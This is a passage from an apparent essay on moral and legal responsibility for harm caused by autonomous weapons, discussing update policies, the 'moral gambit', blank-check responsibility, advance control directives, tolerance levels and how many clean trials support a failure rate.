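| Short tests, 10-day delay | 2 | 2% | 78% |
| Nightly learning, no tests | 90 | 84% | 98% |

The table treats errors in different versions as independent, which they may not be. A dangerous version might also last only one night under the nightly policy but several weeks under the others. A frozen weapon gains no new errors from learning, but it could still become more dangerous if a change in the enemy's decoys led it to mistake more civilian vehicles for armour. Even so, in this example, moving from no updates to fully tested ones brings a large benefit for a small risk, while moving from short tests to none brings a smaller benefit for a much larger risk.

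A defence ministry could reduce the conflict by freezing target recognition between tests while allowing the drone to learn better routes within an area that run-time assurance enforces. The drone could then find the riverbed route without changing how it recognises tanks. New routes still carry some risk, because they may take the drone past vehicles that its testers never considered, but they leave the evidence about target recognition mostly valid.

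Officials could also approve a range of changes in advance. Engineers might, for example, be allowed to add images of new decoys as long as the new version makes no more mistakes than the old one on a set of civilian vehicles used for testing. The American medical-device regulator already lets manufacturers get future software changes approved this way. The method works for changes that somebody can describe beforehand. The test set would need to grow after every incident, because otherwise new versions could keep passing without being tested on vehicles such as armoured tractors.

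### Following the rules and deserving blame

The American directive does not specify who answers for the death if the munition passes every test and review, its operator is properly trained, and it still kills a farmer. The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon to take appropriate care, and the Pentagon's principles make its personnel "responsible for the development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities". These duties are mostly forward-looking, and in this example everyone has fulfilled them.

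The officials who approved fielding are hard to hold responsible for unintended engagements, even though they knew that the acceptable level was not zero. They verified that tests, training and legal reviews met the directive's standards. They did not promise that the weapon would never kill a civilian, and the directive did not require them to accept blame if it did. Trump's memorandum also makes commanders "responsible and accountable", but the obligations it refers to concern free speech, surveillance and privacy, not deaths from misidentified targets.

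British policy is somewhat more explicit about results. Its responsibility principle requires the ministry to establish human responsibility clearly, to ensure accountability for what AI systems do. That may help the farmer's family find somebody who must explain the strike, but that person does not necessarily deserve blame. A senior officer who oversees dozens of projects and followed the rules on this one may have had very little influence on the death.

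Blame is easier to justify when somebody has skipped a step, but it may still be hard to assign. Directive 3000.09 sets no penalty, and a British policy document cannot create a criminal offence, so any punishment has to come from other rules. American service members can face a court martial for disobeying certain regulations or for dereliction of duty, and British service law punishes negligent performance of a duty. Civilian officials are more likely to face dismissal or ordinary workplace discipline. In each case, the investigator must show that a particular person had the duty, which is difficult when the rule assigns it to a whole military service or when several offices share it.

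Alissa Czyz, who directed the Government Accountability Office's review, told reporters that the Pentagon had set out its responsible-AI tenets in a memo rather than a department instruction. An official who departs from guidance in a memo may have made a poor decision without breaking a binding rule.

A waiver would make responsibility easier to trace. If the deputy secretary waived the senior review and the munition then killed the farmer because of a fault that the review would probably have found, investigators would know who had decided to skip it. The directive allows waivers in cases of urgent military need, so the deputy secretary would have broken no rule, but would still have to explain why the need was urgent enough.

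## A proposal that people accept responsibility in advance

When everyone involved with a weapon follows the rules and it still harms the wrong people, the American and British rules do not identify anyone who deserves the blame. In a 2022 article, Taddeo and Blanchard proposed that someone agree, before the weapon is used, to answer for whatever it does. They call this a moral gambit because the person hopes that nothing unforeseen will go wrong and accepts the blame if it does.

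They would allow the gambit only for weapons that are not meant to kill, which rules out the munition that hit the armoured tractor. A hypothetical drone that guards a naval harbour is a better test case. When a boat crosses a line of buoys and ignores a recorded warning, the drone finds the boat's engine and fires a steel bolt into it without human approval. In trials it stopped 300 boats and hurt nobody, but all the boats had outboard engines at the stern. One cold, foggy night, a wooden fishing boat strays over the line. Its crew cannot hear the warning over the engine, which sits under a cover in the middle of the deck, and two of them are sitting on the cover to keep warm. The drone detects the engine's heat and fires, and one of the fishermen loses a foot even though nothing in the drone malfunctioned.

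### Why nobody can impose this responsibility

The argument for the gambit has five steps:

1. Armed forces may use an autonomous weapon only if individual people are responsible, in a meaningful way, for the damage it does.
2. Responsibility is meaningful only if it is justified, fair and accepted by the person who bears it.
3. It would be neither justified nor fair to impose responsibility for damage that the person did not intend and could not have foreseen.
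4. A person who knows that a weapon is unpredictable can still accept that responsibility voluntarily.
5. Armed forces may therefore use an unpredictable weapon only if people freely accept responsibility for what it does.

Taddeo and Blanchard defend the first step by quoting the Nuremberg judgment, which said that crimes against international law "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". They would not accept blaming "the navy" for the injury to the fisherman's foot, and they reject theories of collective responsibility for much the same reason. They also agree with Sparrow that an army owes it even to its enemies that someone accept responsibility for their deaths.

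The second step sets a high standard. Responsibility is justified if the person intended the result and caused it by a decision. It is fair if the person had enough information and understanding to consider the alternatives. Together these requirements cover the four usual conditions for blame. Taddeo and Blanchard add that the person must accept the praise or blame as a judgement on her own character, not merely as part of her job.

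The officer who put the drone on guard does not meet this standard. She meant to stop boats, not to wound anyone, and no briefing could have listed everything the drone might do. Taddeo and Blanchard treat such surprises separately from negligence.

Her superiors are no better placed. Commanders usually bear more responsibility than their subordinates because they have more power and information. But detail gets lost as reports travel upwards, so an admiral may know less about how the drone behaves in fog than the sailor who launches it. Taddeo and Blanchard regard this as a practical problem that better reporting could solve. Unpredictability is a harder problem, because a responsible commander must be able to control a subordinate and have reason to know what the subordinate is doing, and unpredictability weakens both.

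The remaining option is for people to accept responsibility voluntarily. Everyone who knowingly takes part in designing, developing or using the weapon makes this gambit, but those who deploy it make the gambit only if they are free to refuse. Nobody can order a person to accept responsibility, and it cannot come automatically with a job. The person accepts responsibility for everything the weapon might do in a particular operation, which goes further than agreeing to take part in a dangerous mission, as any soldier might.

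The gambit also covers praise. On Taddeo and Blanchard's view, an officer who had accepted responsibility for a drone's surprises could claim some credit when it found the safe approach along the riverbed. This seems to give her slightly too much credit, since she contributed only a willingness to take the risk.

### What the institution owes the person who accepts

Because the gambit puts a heavy burden on individuals, Taddeo and Blanchard hold that defence institutions have a fundamental duty to support them. The institution and the people making the gambit must establish all possible measures to limit the harm that unpredicted behaviour may cause and to make use of any good. This is stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which requires only an acceptable level of risk. The demand makes more sense if it means every measure that still lets the drone do its job. Taken literally, it would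 be too strict, because the surest way to prevent harm is not to use the drone. Eight recommendations give the details.

They begin with the choice of software, which should be interpretable and not merely explainable. Engineers usually explain an opaque neural network by building a separate, simpler model afterwards to approximate its decisions. Suppose the simpler model matches the harbour drone's network on 970 boats out of 1,000. For the other 30, it explains a decision that the drone did not make, and those are probably the unusual boats that the officer most needs to know about.

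People can follow an interpretable model directly because its designers have forced it to obey rules that suit the task, such as a rule that a certain factor may push the decision in only one direction. Taddeo and Blanchard take the distinction from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. The drone's designers could require that a person near the engine always makes the drone less ready to fire. That might have saved the fisherman's foot, provided the camera could tell a warm person from a warm engine cover. Engineers find image recognition of people the hardest part to reduce to readable rules, so a weapon with an interpretable decision rule may still depend on an opaque network to recognise people.

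The second recommendation is to assess predictability. The supplier and the navy should find out which features of the drone and the harbour make the drone's choice of target hard to predict, and then improve them. To do this, the testers would have to vary the position of the engine, the weather, and where people stand or sit, rather than repeat a successful trial 300 times.

Two further recommendations concern the people who decide whether to use the weapon. They need a high level of technical understanding, both of the weapon and of the place where it will be used, so that they can recognise where it might fail. They also need traceability, which means seeing how the supplier designed and developed the drone and how the navy bought it, and receiving relevant news promptly. If an engineer notices that the software follows heat, the officer at the harbour should hear about it before she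 next launches the drone. Both measures make it fairer to hold the officer to what she accepted, although they do not make the drone more predictable.

Somebody must also justify each use by weighing the risks against the benefits and asking whether the drone is necessary, taking into account the safety of the navy's own people. If a floating barrier would protect the harbour just as well, the navy has no reason to put fishermen at risk. When the drone is necessary, the navy must still minimise the chance that it kills anyone. Taddeo and Blanchard suggest much the same methods as for conventional weapons, such as judging proportionality and studying the area, along with a remote switch. The switch is more useful here than in a Patriot control station if the drone waits, say, 40 seconds between its warning and its shot, and a sailor is watching through the camera.

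The last two recommendations apply mainly after something has gone wrong. The navy needs a procedure to identify mistakes, measure their effects and make amends. It should also have auditors check the weapon and how the navy buys and uses weapons, to find weaknesses early. Auditors who read the trial reports might well have asked why every test boat had an outboard engine.

The eight recommendations are almost entirely about harm. Knowledgeable officers are supposed to understand a weapon's potential as well as its faults, and a risk assessment includes benefits, but none of the recommendations provides for finding and keeping useful unexpected behaviour. An obvious addition would be to replay missions to judge new tactics, as Lockheed's experts did with simulated dogfights.

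### Who answers for the fisherman

Suppose the navy followed all eight recommendations. It tested inboard engines, discovered that the drone follows heat, and told the officer there was a small risk to anyone close to an engine. The officer accepted responsibility in writing. But nobody had thought of a crew sitting on the engine cover, and the sailor who was watching saw only fog.

Under the gambit, the officer is morally responsible for the injury, along with the designers and developers who made the same commitment. The navy owes the fisherman an explanation and compensation, but Taddeo and Blanchard say that redress does not override the praise or blame that individuals deserve, so the navy's good conduct does not reduce the officer's blame. That conduct also makes her acceptance valid, since only a well-informed person can make the gambit. An officer may therefore be more exposed to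 blame if her navy was conscientious than if it was careless.

Suppose that the navy skipped two of the eight, the assessment of predictability and traceability. One of the supplier's engineers had written that the software relied on heat and had never been exposed to an inboard engine, but the note stayed in a procurement file and the officer accepted responsibility without reading it. Her acceptance resembles a patient's signature on a consent form that left out the main risk, and it would be unfair to hold her to it. The people who cancelled the assessment and failed to pass on the note were negligent in the ordinary sense, so an investigator can blame them without relying on a theory of gambits. The officer may still deserve criticism if she asked no questions.

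*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap created by AI comes from deliberate or negligent institutional choices and is not inherent in the technology. This describes the navy with the lost note well, but it is less convincing for the navy that did everything right, because that navy made no such choice.

The result would be different again if the navy had omitted redress and auditing. The lack of a compensation scheme would not have caused the injury or kept anything from the officer, so her acceptance would stand, though the navy would separately wrong the fisherman by having no way to pay him. An audit might have exposed the narrow trials in time, and if so, the officials who cancelled it would share the blame. They would certainly share it if the drone hit a second fishing boat a month later. The result in each version depends on whether the missing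 step would have changed what the officer knew or what the drone did, which a count of completed recommendations would not show.

### The blank check

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, had already suggested that responsibility could rest on an agreement. Under what they call "blank check" responsibility, a person of high military or political standing accepts responsibility for everything that autonomous robots do, even if nothing except the agreement connects her to their actions. She enjoys the prestige of the office and in return accepts that part of her freedom depends on events she cannot predict. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse such weapons. They claim only that if a state uses them, someone can fairly be held responsible, because that person gave informed consent.

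If a defence minister had accepted responsibility in advance for whatever the navy's drones did, a fisherman harmed by one would know whom to blame without working out who had read which file. But the minister may never have heard of that drone or the harbour where it was used. Taddeo and Blanchard object that this arrangement makes responsibility "nominal", because it is based on people's office rather than on what they intended or decided, and that it risks creating scapegoats. They want to hold responsible the person who chose to use that drone in that place.

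The philosophers replied to this and other criticisms ten years after their original article. Champagne and Tonkens (2023), in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, classify ways of blaming a human by who proposes it and when:

| | Before the harm | After the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The person volunteers** | Blank check | Martyrdom |
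| **Others choose the person** | Framing | Scapegoating |

A fifth option is to pretend that the robot is to blame, and they compare this to the medieval trial of a pig. They argue that framing and scapegoating are unjust because the person blamed never agreed to it. A martyr does agree, but too late to prevent anything, and a decent community should not punish a person for a disaster she had no part in. The blank check is the only option in which a person consents while the deployment can still be called off.

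Their later version is closer to the gambit than the original was. The person who activates the robot must now vouch for it first. The fisherman's injury would then not have happened without her, which gives her a causal connection to it that a minister's general signature would not. The connection is loose, though, because the injury also depended on the mechanic who charged the battery.

Champagne and Tonkens also claim that the blank check deters carelessness better than the alternatives. Somebody who faces punishment for a robot's mistakes has good reason to keep testing it. That seems right if the punishment is real, but Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, doubts that armed forces would hold an official to account if the risk they accepted turned out badly.

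Champagne and Tonkens recognise that their proposal could also deter people too much, leaving useful machines in storage because nobody dares to vouch for them. They answer that less autonomous robots could provide most or all of the benefits. This is doubtful for the harbour drone. An officer who must answer for every surprise might let it fire only at types of engine on an approved list. The fisherman would not have lost his foot, but an attacker in a home-made boat might get through. Champagne and Tonkens mention that a person who vouches for a robot could also be praised for what it does well, but they concentrate on blame for simplicity. A navy that wants to keep useful unpredicted behaviour would have to treat praise as seriously as blame.

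The two proposals also cover different machines. Champagne and Tonkens follow Sparrow and imagine a robot that chooses its own goals and can reject its programmed rules. They say that existing remote and semi-autonomous military robots raise no such problem. The harbour drone always pursues the goal its makers gave it, so by Champagne and Tonkens's standard it might count as a complicated tool, covered by ordinary negligence rules. Taddeo and Blanchard's broader definition clearly includes the drone.

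### Whether acceptance can replace intention and foresight

Signing a document does not change the fact that the officer neither intended nor foresaw hurting a fisherman. If blame requires intention and foresight, it is hard to see how signing could make her blameworthy.

Taddeo and Blanchard seem to answer that the conditions apply to a different act, that of deploying the weapon. The officer intended to deploy it and understood that it was unpredictable. Those facts are relevant, but they were true before she signed. A man who throws bricks off a roof is responsible for the people they hit whether or not he accepted responsibility in advance. Likewise, the officer is to blame for a reckless deployment even if she refused to sign. If she took a reasonable risk with care, it is unclear what she did wrong, with or without her signature.

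The philosopher Kiener makes a similar objection to the blank check. According to Champagne and Tonkens, he holds that blame requires fault and that a declaration cannot create fault where there was none. They reply that indirect fault is enough when the person has consented to it, especially when no other kind of fault is available. The last part of this reply is weak, because a community's strong desire to blame somebody does not show that anybody deserves blame.

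Taddeo and Blanchard's everyday examples of vouching are more convincing. A parent who guarantees a grown child's mortgage owes the bank money if the child stops paying, although the parent did nothing wrong. People can take on debts and duties by agreeing to them. In the same way, the officer could take on a duty to face the fisherman, explain why she used the drone and help to put things right. Kiener similarly thinks that people involved in developing or using an AI system can make themselves answerable for the harm it does, even after the harm has happened. But Taddeo and Blanchard say the person must accept a judgement of character, and the mortgage example does not support this, because nobody thinks worse of the parent's character when the child defaults.

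The proposal also raises the question of how much a person can accept without knowing what it is. Champagne and Tonkens distinguish between not knowing whether a familiar kind of harm will occur and not knowing what kinds of harm are possible. The officer knew that people on boats could get hurt. Suppose instead that the bolt had missed, sunk and cut a power cable to a hospital. Champagne and Tonkens would hold her responsible for that too, because the responsibility she accepted includes new kinds of harm. They also say that a person can hardly be blamed for an "unknown-unknown", so her acceptance must depend on her knowing that an autonomous machine can produce new kinds of harm. The less a harm resembles anything she considered, the less she seems to have consented to it.

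The proposal also makes blame depend on luck. Suppose two officers guard identical harbours with identical drones, having taken the same care and signed the same form. A fishing boat strays into one of the harbours and the drones attack it. Under the proposal, only that harbour's officer has to accept blame. Champagne and Tonkens admit that this involves moral luck, but point out that the decision to vouch was not itself a matter of luck. Both officers made that decision, however, so it cannot explain why only one of them deserves blame, though it would explain why both owed something to anyone their drones might injure.

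### Consent in a hierarchy

The proposal depends on people being free to refuse responsibility, but armed forces operate by giving orders. Champagne and Tonkens mention the word "voluntold", for people whose superiors have volunteered them. A captain who asks a lieutenant to accept responsibility for a drone also writes the lieutenant's performance report. The lieutenant may sign because she wants promotion, or because refusing would leave a harbour undefended and her friends in danger.

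If she signs under pressure, she has not made a gambit by Taddeo and Blanchard's rules, and they cannot blame her for what the drone does. The captain who pressured her could be responsible instead, if he knew enough about the drone and had freely accepted responsibility himself. If he had not, nobody who deployed the drone made the gambit, and the navy should not have used it.

Another difficulty with free consent is that the people who accept will be unusually optimistic about the risk. Suppose the real chance of a serious injury over a year is 2%, and officers will sign only if they believe it is below 1%. Only those who underestimate the risk by more than half will sign. A navy that asks one officer after another until somebody agrees is likely to end up with one of its most optimistic officers.

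Some of these problems have practical remedies. Officers could give their answers to somebody outside their chain of command, who would keep refusals out of their personnel files. The navy could also publish how many officers refused. If nobody has ever refused to sign for any weapon, the consent is probably not free. Repeated refusals to sign for one drone would be a useful warning about it. These measures would work better in a peacetime harbour than under fire, where an officer has little time to think and may have no other weapon.

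### The exclusion of lethal weapons

Taddeo and Blanchard would forbid the gambit for lethal autonomous weapons, even if an officer is willing to make it, because she would be risking other people's lives. For civilians, they rely on the principle of distinction. Using a weapon that cannot predictably distinguish civilians from legitimate targets does not respect civilians' immunity from attack.

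The argument is harder to make for soldiers, since many theorists hold that they give up the right not to be killed when they go to war. Taddeo and Blanchard accept this for the sake of argument, but reply that soldiers on both sides give up the right under shared rules, one of which forbids killing them in a wanton or cavalier way. On this view, soldiers expect their deaths to be intended and do not agree to die because someone's gambit on a machine failed. Taddeo and Blanchard allow that an extreme emergency, in which a nation's survival is at stake, could in theory make lethal autonomous weapons necessary, but they think this implausible in practice.

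Ordinary weapons raise a difficulty for this argument. Artillery shells scatter and kill soldiers nobody aimed at, and few people think that each such death breaks the rules between armies. One could answer that gunners know roughly where their shells will scatter, whereas an autonomous weapon may pick out a kind of target that nobody considered. The size of this difference depends on how unpredictable the weapon is, and an autonomous weapon within tight limits may be more predictable than an old rocket launcher. The fisherman also never agreed to the risk he ran. Anyone who holds that gambling with other people's lives is always wrong needs to explain why gambling with their feet is sometimes permissible.

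So it matters a great deal which weapons count as lethal. Taddeo and Blanchard classify a weapon by the purpose for which a force uses it, not by its effects. A lethal weapon is one used with the aim of killing or permanently injuring people. A weapon used to destroy or disable equipment is non-lethal, although they acknowledge that it may kill somebody. The harbour drone is non-lethal on this definition, even though the loss of a foot is a permanent injury, which is the kind of result that makes lethal weapons unacceptable.

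The definition is easy to abuse. An army could say that its loitering munition is intended to destroy equipment, such as tanks, and not to kill the crews. Taddeo and Blanchard have a partial defence, because they also mention the actual conditions of deployment, and anybody who attacks an occupied tank with a warhead expects to kill the people inside. But this defence makes the classification depend on expected effects again, so the same munition would be non-lethal against an unattended radar and lethal against an occupied tank. Classifying each use by its expected effects would be more honest, and it would put the harbour drone on a scale of risk with other weapons instead of in a separate, safe category.

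A scale needs a cut-off, but Taddeo and Blanchard leave it to later work to say what level would be acceptable. They require a high level of assurance that the navy has reduced the risk of unintended deaths to the lowest possible level. At the usual 95% confidence level, the 300 clean trials rule out only a rate of serious injury above about 1 in 100. If the drone stops 200 boats in its working life and the rate is 1 in 100, the chance of at least one serious injury is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. At 1 in 1,000 the chance falls to 18%, but the navy would need about 3,000 clean trials on boats like those it will meet to support that rate.

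The right cut-off also depends on what the navy would do otherwise. Suppose that sailors with machine guns kill or maim somebody in 2% of the encounters in which they stop a boat, and the drone does so in 0.5%. Over 200 encounters, the sailors would kill or maim about four people and the drone about one, so rejecting the drone would mean about three more people killed or maimed. But commanders may use a weapon more freely if everyone calls it non-lethal. If they move the line of buoys outwards and the drone stops 1,000 boats, it would be expected to kill or maim five people, more than the four expected from the sailors' 200 encounters.

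Taddeo (2024) keeps the proposal and devotes a chapter of *Ethics of artificial intelligence in defense* to the moral gambit. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), the book bases its framework on AI ethics and just war theory and makes recommendations for policy-makers and practitioners.

### Writing the acceptance down

An officer's promise to answer for anything the weapon does shows little about what she understood when she made it. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a document that would show more, called an advance control directive. It is modelled on advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. A commander would prepare the directive before a mission in which the weapon will act too fast for anyone to follow, act so slowly that people's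 attention wanders, or operate out of radio contact.

Before signing, the commander works through the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers, operational experts and specialists in decision-making. They slow down fast events and speed up slow ones so she can consider each decision at a human pace. The directive then describes the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it needs, and the missions it may carry out. It states the commander's aims, how much risk she will tolerate, the safety procedures, and the records the weapon must keep. It also separates the functions for which the manufacturer is responsible from the behaviour the commander has authorised.

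For the harbour drone, such a directive might allow shots only at boats under 12 metres long, in visibility of at least 300 metres, and with nobody within 2 metres of the engine. It might also require the drone to break off and report if it cannot check one of these conditions. The visibility rule alone would have spared the fisherman. People could have written that rule without thinking of men on an engine cover, because they only needed to realise that the drone should not fire when nobody can see what is on the deck.

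The directive would also help with consent. Devitt holds that commanders cannot bear moral responsibility if they were coerced, manipulated or given partial information to suit an agenda. A good record of the planning would show what the commander heard and whom she questioned. In medicine, a directive carries more legal weight if the patient talked with experts repeatedly and at length. A military court could treat an officer's directive in the same way, and give very little weight to a form she signed five minutes before launch. As a general rule, Devitt suggests, senior commanders would need to understand the main points of each directive under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment, a nearly open-ended commitment, though they would know what they were agreeing to.

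Devitt thinks any justified use of an autonomous weapon, lethal or non-lethal, should have a directive that sets out the justification. She gives smart torpedoes sent to disable a ship as one of the less controversial cases, with less chance of unintended harm. The fishing boat example suggests some caution here, since disabling a vessel is safe only if its crew are well away from the part the weapon hits.

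Devitt acknowledges that the medical comparison has limits. Advance care directives have some benefits, but researchers have found plenty of evidence that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and real cases rarely match the ones that patients discussed. War is at least as changeable. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions they have planned for, and that the machine's side of the agreement will not change. But a drone can follow every instruction and still surprise its commander, and Devitt accepts that a contract may not fully explain emergent behaviour. Devitt also points out that the commander may risk her career and her peace of mind. However, patients sign for what doctors will do to their own bodies, whereas a commander signs for what will happen to other people, such as the fisherman, who have not agreed to anything.

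A navy could combine the two ideas by ending the directive with a clause in which the commander accepts responsibility for harm that the instructions do not cover. The instructions would show what she had foreseen, and the clause would be her gambit on the rest. An investigator could then check whether the drone had broken an instruction, whether the commander had given a careless one, or whether the harm fell outside everything the planners had discussed. The clause would matter only in the last case, where the commander would have to explain her decision to the fisherman. People could still disagree about whether she had done anything wrong.

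## Proposals that rest on institutional duties

Unlike the moral gambit, two other accounts don't need anyone to volunteer to answer for whatever a weapon does. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, ask how much risk a weapon may impose and on whom, and give governments the duty of setting the limit. Seumas Miller (2025) looks at the jobs of the people who design, approve, launch and supervise the weapon, and holds them jointly responsible for what they do with it.

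### Bridges, drugs and the tolerance level

Simpson and Müller reply to Sparrow, who thought nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime by a highly autonomous machine. He compared such machines with child soldiers, who understand too little to be fully responsible for what they do. Simpson and Müller think the comparison undermines his argument. The Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, abducted children and made them fight, and its leader, Joseph Kony, is plainly responsible for the people those children killed. Adults who give a dangerous task to somebody incompetent are negligent, just as a driving instructor is negligent if he lets a learner drive alone.

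That covers an army that deploys an incompetent machine, but an army may also test a machine properly, deploy it with care and still see it kill the wrong person. For this case, Simpson and Müller borrow the engineering term "tolerance level", meaning the degree of reliability that a system ought to have. Whoever sets this level weighs the cost of building the system, its value, the expected harm from failure and who would suffer that harm.

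Suppose a bridge is required to last 100 years and carry vehicles of up to 5 tons. If a driver takes a 7-ton truck over it and it collapses, he is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, she is responsible, and probably the inspector is too. But if a flood expected only once in 300 years destroys the bridge and kills people, the deaths may be nobody's fault. The bridge was not required to withstand such a flood, and the money for a stronger one could do more good elsewhere.

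Simpson and Müller imagine a rule that the malaria drug mefloquine may cause hallucinations in at most 1 patient in 1,000. One hallucinating patient does not show that the drug breaks this rule, so somebody has to count the cases across the whole population. A bridge is different, because a single collapse can show that it failed its requirement. If the drug's rate is acceptable, the company is still responsible for the harm to a patient who hallucinates, because it knowingly sells a drug that can cause hallucinations, and it may owe the patient compensation. But the company does not deserve blame, because nobody can be blamed for failing to do more than morality required.

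Simpson and Müller call a failure "inside" the tolerance level if the required reliability should have prevented it, and "outside" if the requirement did not cover it, as with the collapse in the great flood. These terms are easy to misread because most engineers would say that a drug with an acceptable rate of side effects was performing within tolerance, whereas Simpson and Müller put the side effects that the rate allows outside it.

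For the loitering munition that attacks armoured vehicles, their scheme gives these results:

| Why the munition killed a civilian | Who is to blame |
|---|---|
| The government never set or enforced a standard. | Public authorities |
| Engineers built a munition that makes more errors than the standard allows. | The engineers |
| A commander used it in conditions that its approval excluded. | The commander |
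| The munition met a proper standard, the commander kept to the limits, and it made one of the errors that the standard allows. | Nobody |

Simpson and Müller admit that the last row is still a kind of responsibility gap, which they call a blameworthiness gap, but they think armies can accept it. The attack infringed the dead civilian's right not to be attacked. They hold, however, that an act can infringe a right without being wrong, as when someone diverts a runaway trolley from five workers towards one.

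### Who bears the risk

Everything in the last row depends on whether any mistakes by an autonomous weapon are morally permissible. There is a good argument that none are. If country B sends munitions into country A instead of soldiers, B's soldiers are safe at home, while A's farmers face a new danger that they never agreed to and don't benefit from. Simpson and Müller compare this to a version of *The Wind in the Willows* in which only Toads have cars, and somebody, usually a Toad, is to blame whenever a car runs over a Mole.

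They answer the argument with an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death. They take policies E and F from him and add G.

| Policy | Risk after the policy | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
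| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but makes a million people five times more likely to die than before, for the sake of the others. Lenman thinks this is wrong, because anyone who imposes a risk must take precautions for the safety of each person affected and be able to justify the risk to each of them. Policy G is unequal too, but nobody is worse off under it than under no policy.

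Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can resemble G. The farmers should compare their risk with what they would face if human soldiers fought the same war, not with their risk in peacetime. If a force that includes autonomous weapons exposes civilians to a lower risk of wrongful death than an all-human force would, the farmers gain as well, though B's soldiers gain more. Similarly, villagers below a new dam face a risk that it will burst, but they are better off if floods posed a greater risk to them before it was built.

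This gives two conditions, and the weapon must meet the stricter one. First, r₂ must be lower than r₁, so an army may not protect its own soldiers by putting enemy civilians in more danger. Second, r₂ must be as low as technologically feasible. Presumably the weapon must still be able to do its job, since r₂ would be lowest if it never fired.

Measuring risk this way also captures some useful surprises that a count of accidents would miss. If a drone finds a route along a riverbed that keeps it away from a village, r₂ falls. A surprise that only helps the army win does not change r₂, so a regulator would have to value it separately.

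Simpson and Müller expect some weapons to pass, most obviously in the air, underwater, in space and over almost empty land. They also suggest machines that patrol the border of eastern Ukraine and attack armour and artillery, whose heat and shape are usually distinctive. But such a machine might misidentify a tractor as armour if a farmer has welded steel plate to it.

His case also shows that average risk can fall while one group's risk rises. Suppose 10,000 villagers each face a 1 in 1,000 risk of wrongful death from human soldiers, or 10 expected deaths. With the munition, 9,900 of them face a risk of 1 in 5,000, but the 100 who drive plated tractors face a risk of 1 in 50. Expected deaths fall from 10 to about 4, but the tractor drivers' risk becomes 20 times as high. As with policy F, Simpson and Müller's own reasoning should forbid this. A regulator would therefore have to estimate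 r₂ separately for each group, but until the first accident perhaps nobody would know that tractor drivers needed their own estimate.

Some people might prefer a higher risk of death from a person to a lower risk from a machine. Simpson and Müller concede that if enough people held this preference strongly, autonomous weapons might have to be perfect to be used at all. They expect the preference to fade as robots become familiar, just as shoppers' dislike of self-checkout tills did. Unlike people at risk from these weapons, however, shoppers can usually avoid the machine.

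Simpson and Müller conclude that governments must set a tolerance level and license a weapon only after thorough testing and inspection, on behalf of the people at risk, who can neither consent nor test the weapon themselves. International organisations would have to hold badly governed states to the laws of war. Simpson and Müller's slogan is "Regulate; don't ban", but they leave open other objections, such as the concern that a country may become too willing to go to war if its weapons spare its own soldiers.

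### Proving a failure rate

A regulator who sets a limit needs evidence that a weapon meets it. Suppose the limit is one wrongful strike in 1,000 engagements, where an engagement is any occasion on which the munition must decide whether to attack a vehicle. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate *p* that would have given such a clean record only a 5% chance:

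(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

To support a rate below 1 in 1,000, testers therefore need 3,000 clean trials. Each failure during testing raises the number:

| Failures during testing | Trials needed to support a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
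| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 7,750 |

Engineers will usually want to fix the software after a failure. The fix creates a new version, and they can rely on results from the old trials only if they can show that the fix changed nothing else.

Requiring a test with no failures also rejects some good weapons. A munition with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, has a 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or 74%, chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, so testers would reject it about a quarter of the time. A larger test that allowed a few failures would be fairer but more expensive.

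A munition that passes the test may still kill people wrongfully. If its rate of wrongful strikes is 1 in 1,000 engagements, an army that uses it in 10,000 engagements should expect about ten. The true rate may be much lower, since 3,000 trials without a wrongful strike show only that it is unlikely to be above 1 in 1,000. But a government that licenses the weapon on this evidence has to be willing to accept about ten wrongful strikes in 10,000 engagements.

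Simpson and Müller would accept them if human soldiers would have done worse and engineers could do no better. Checking this also requires knowing r₁, but armies do not test their soldiers in 3,000 trials. A count from past wars would combine results from different enemies, terrain and orders. Simpson and Müller call it a deep and difficult question whether autonomous weapons will be safer for civilians. They cite the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thinks they probably will be, and the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who thinks the opposite.

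### When the battlefield differs from the tests

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same mix of situations as the war, but often neither is true.

The overall failure rate is an average of the rates in different situations, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose the munition attacks half of the plated tractors it meets and makes no other mistakes. If the 3,000 trials include no plated tractors, it will pass without a failure. In a district where plated tractors make up 2% of the vehicles it meets, its failure rate will be 1%, ten times the bound, and 10,000 engagements will produce about 100 wrongful strikes. Testers would almost certainly have noticed the fault if 2% of the trials had included plated tractors, because they would have seen 60 of them. If only three trials had included one, there would have been a 1 in 8 chance that the munition attacked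 none of them.

Trials are not independent if they resemble each other too closely. If testers film 30 scenes and make 100 slightly different versions of each, they have run 3,000 trials but may have learned little more than they would have from 30. After 30 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%.

An enemy is a harder problem than bad weather because he changes the conditions on purpose. Once he notices that the munition attacks steel plate, he can park his tanks among tractors, or give farmers plate for their tractors so that munitions are wasted on them. If plated tractors rise from 2% of encounters to 40%, the failure rate rises from 1% to 20% without any change in the software. Simpson and Müller expect enemies to learn which camouflage works and to use civilians as shields. No number of earlier trials can rule this out, because the enemy chooses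 his tactics after the tests.

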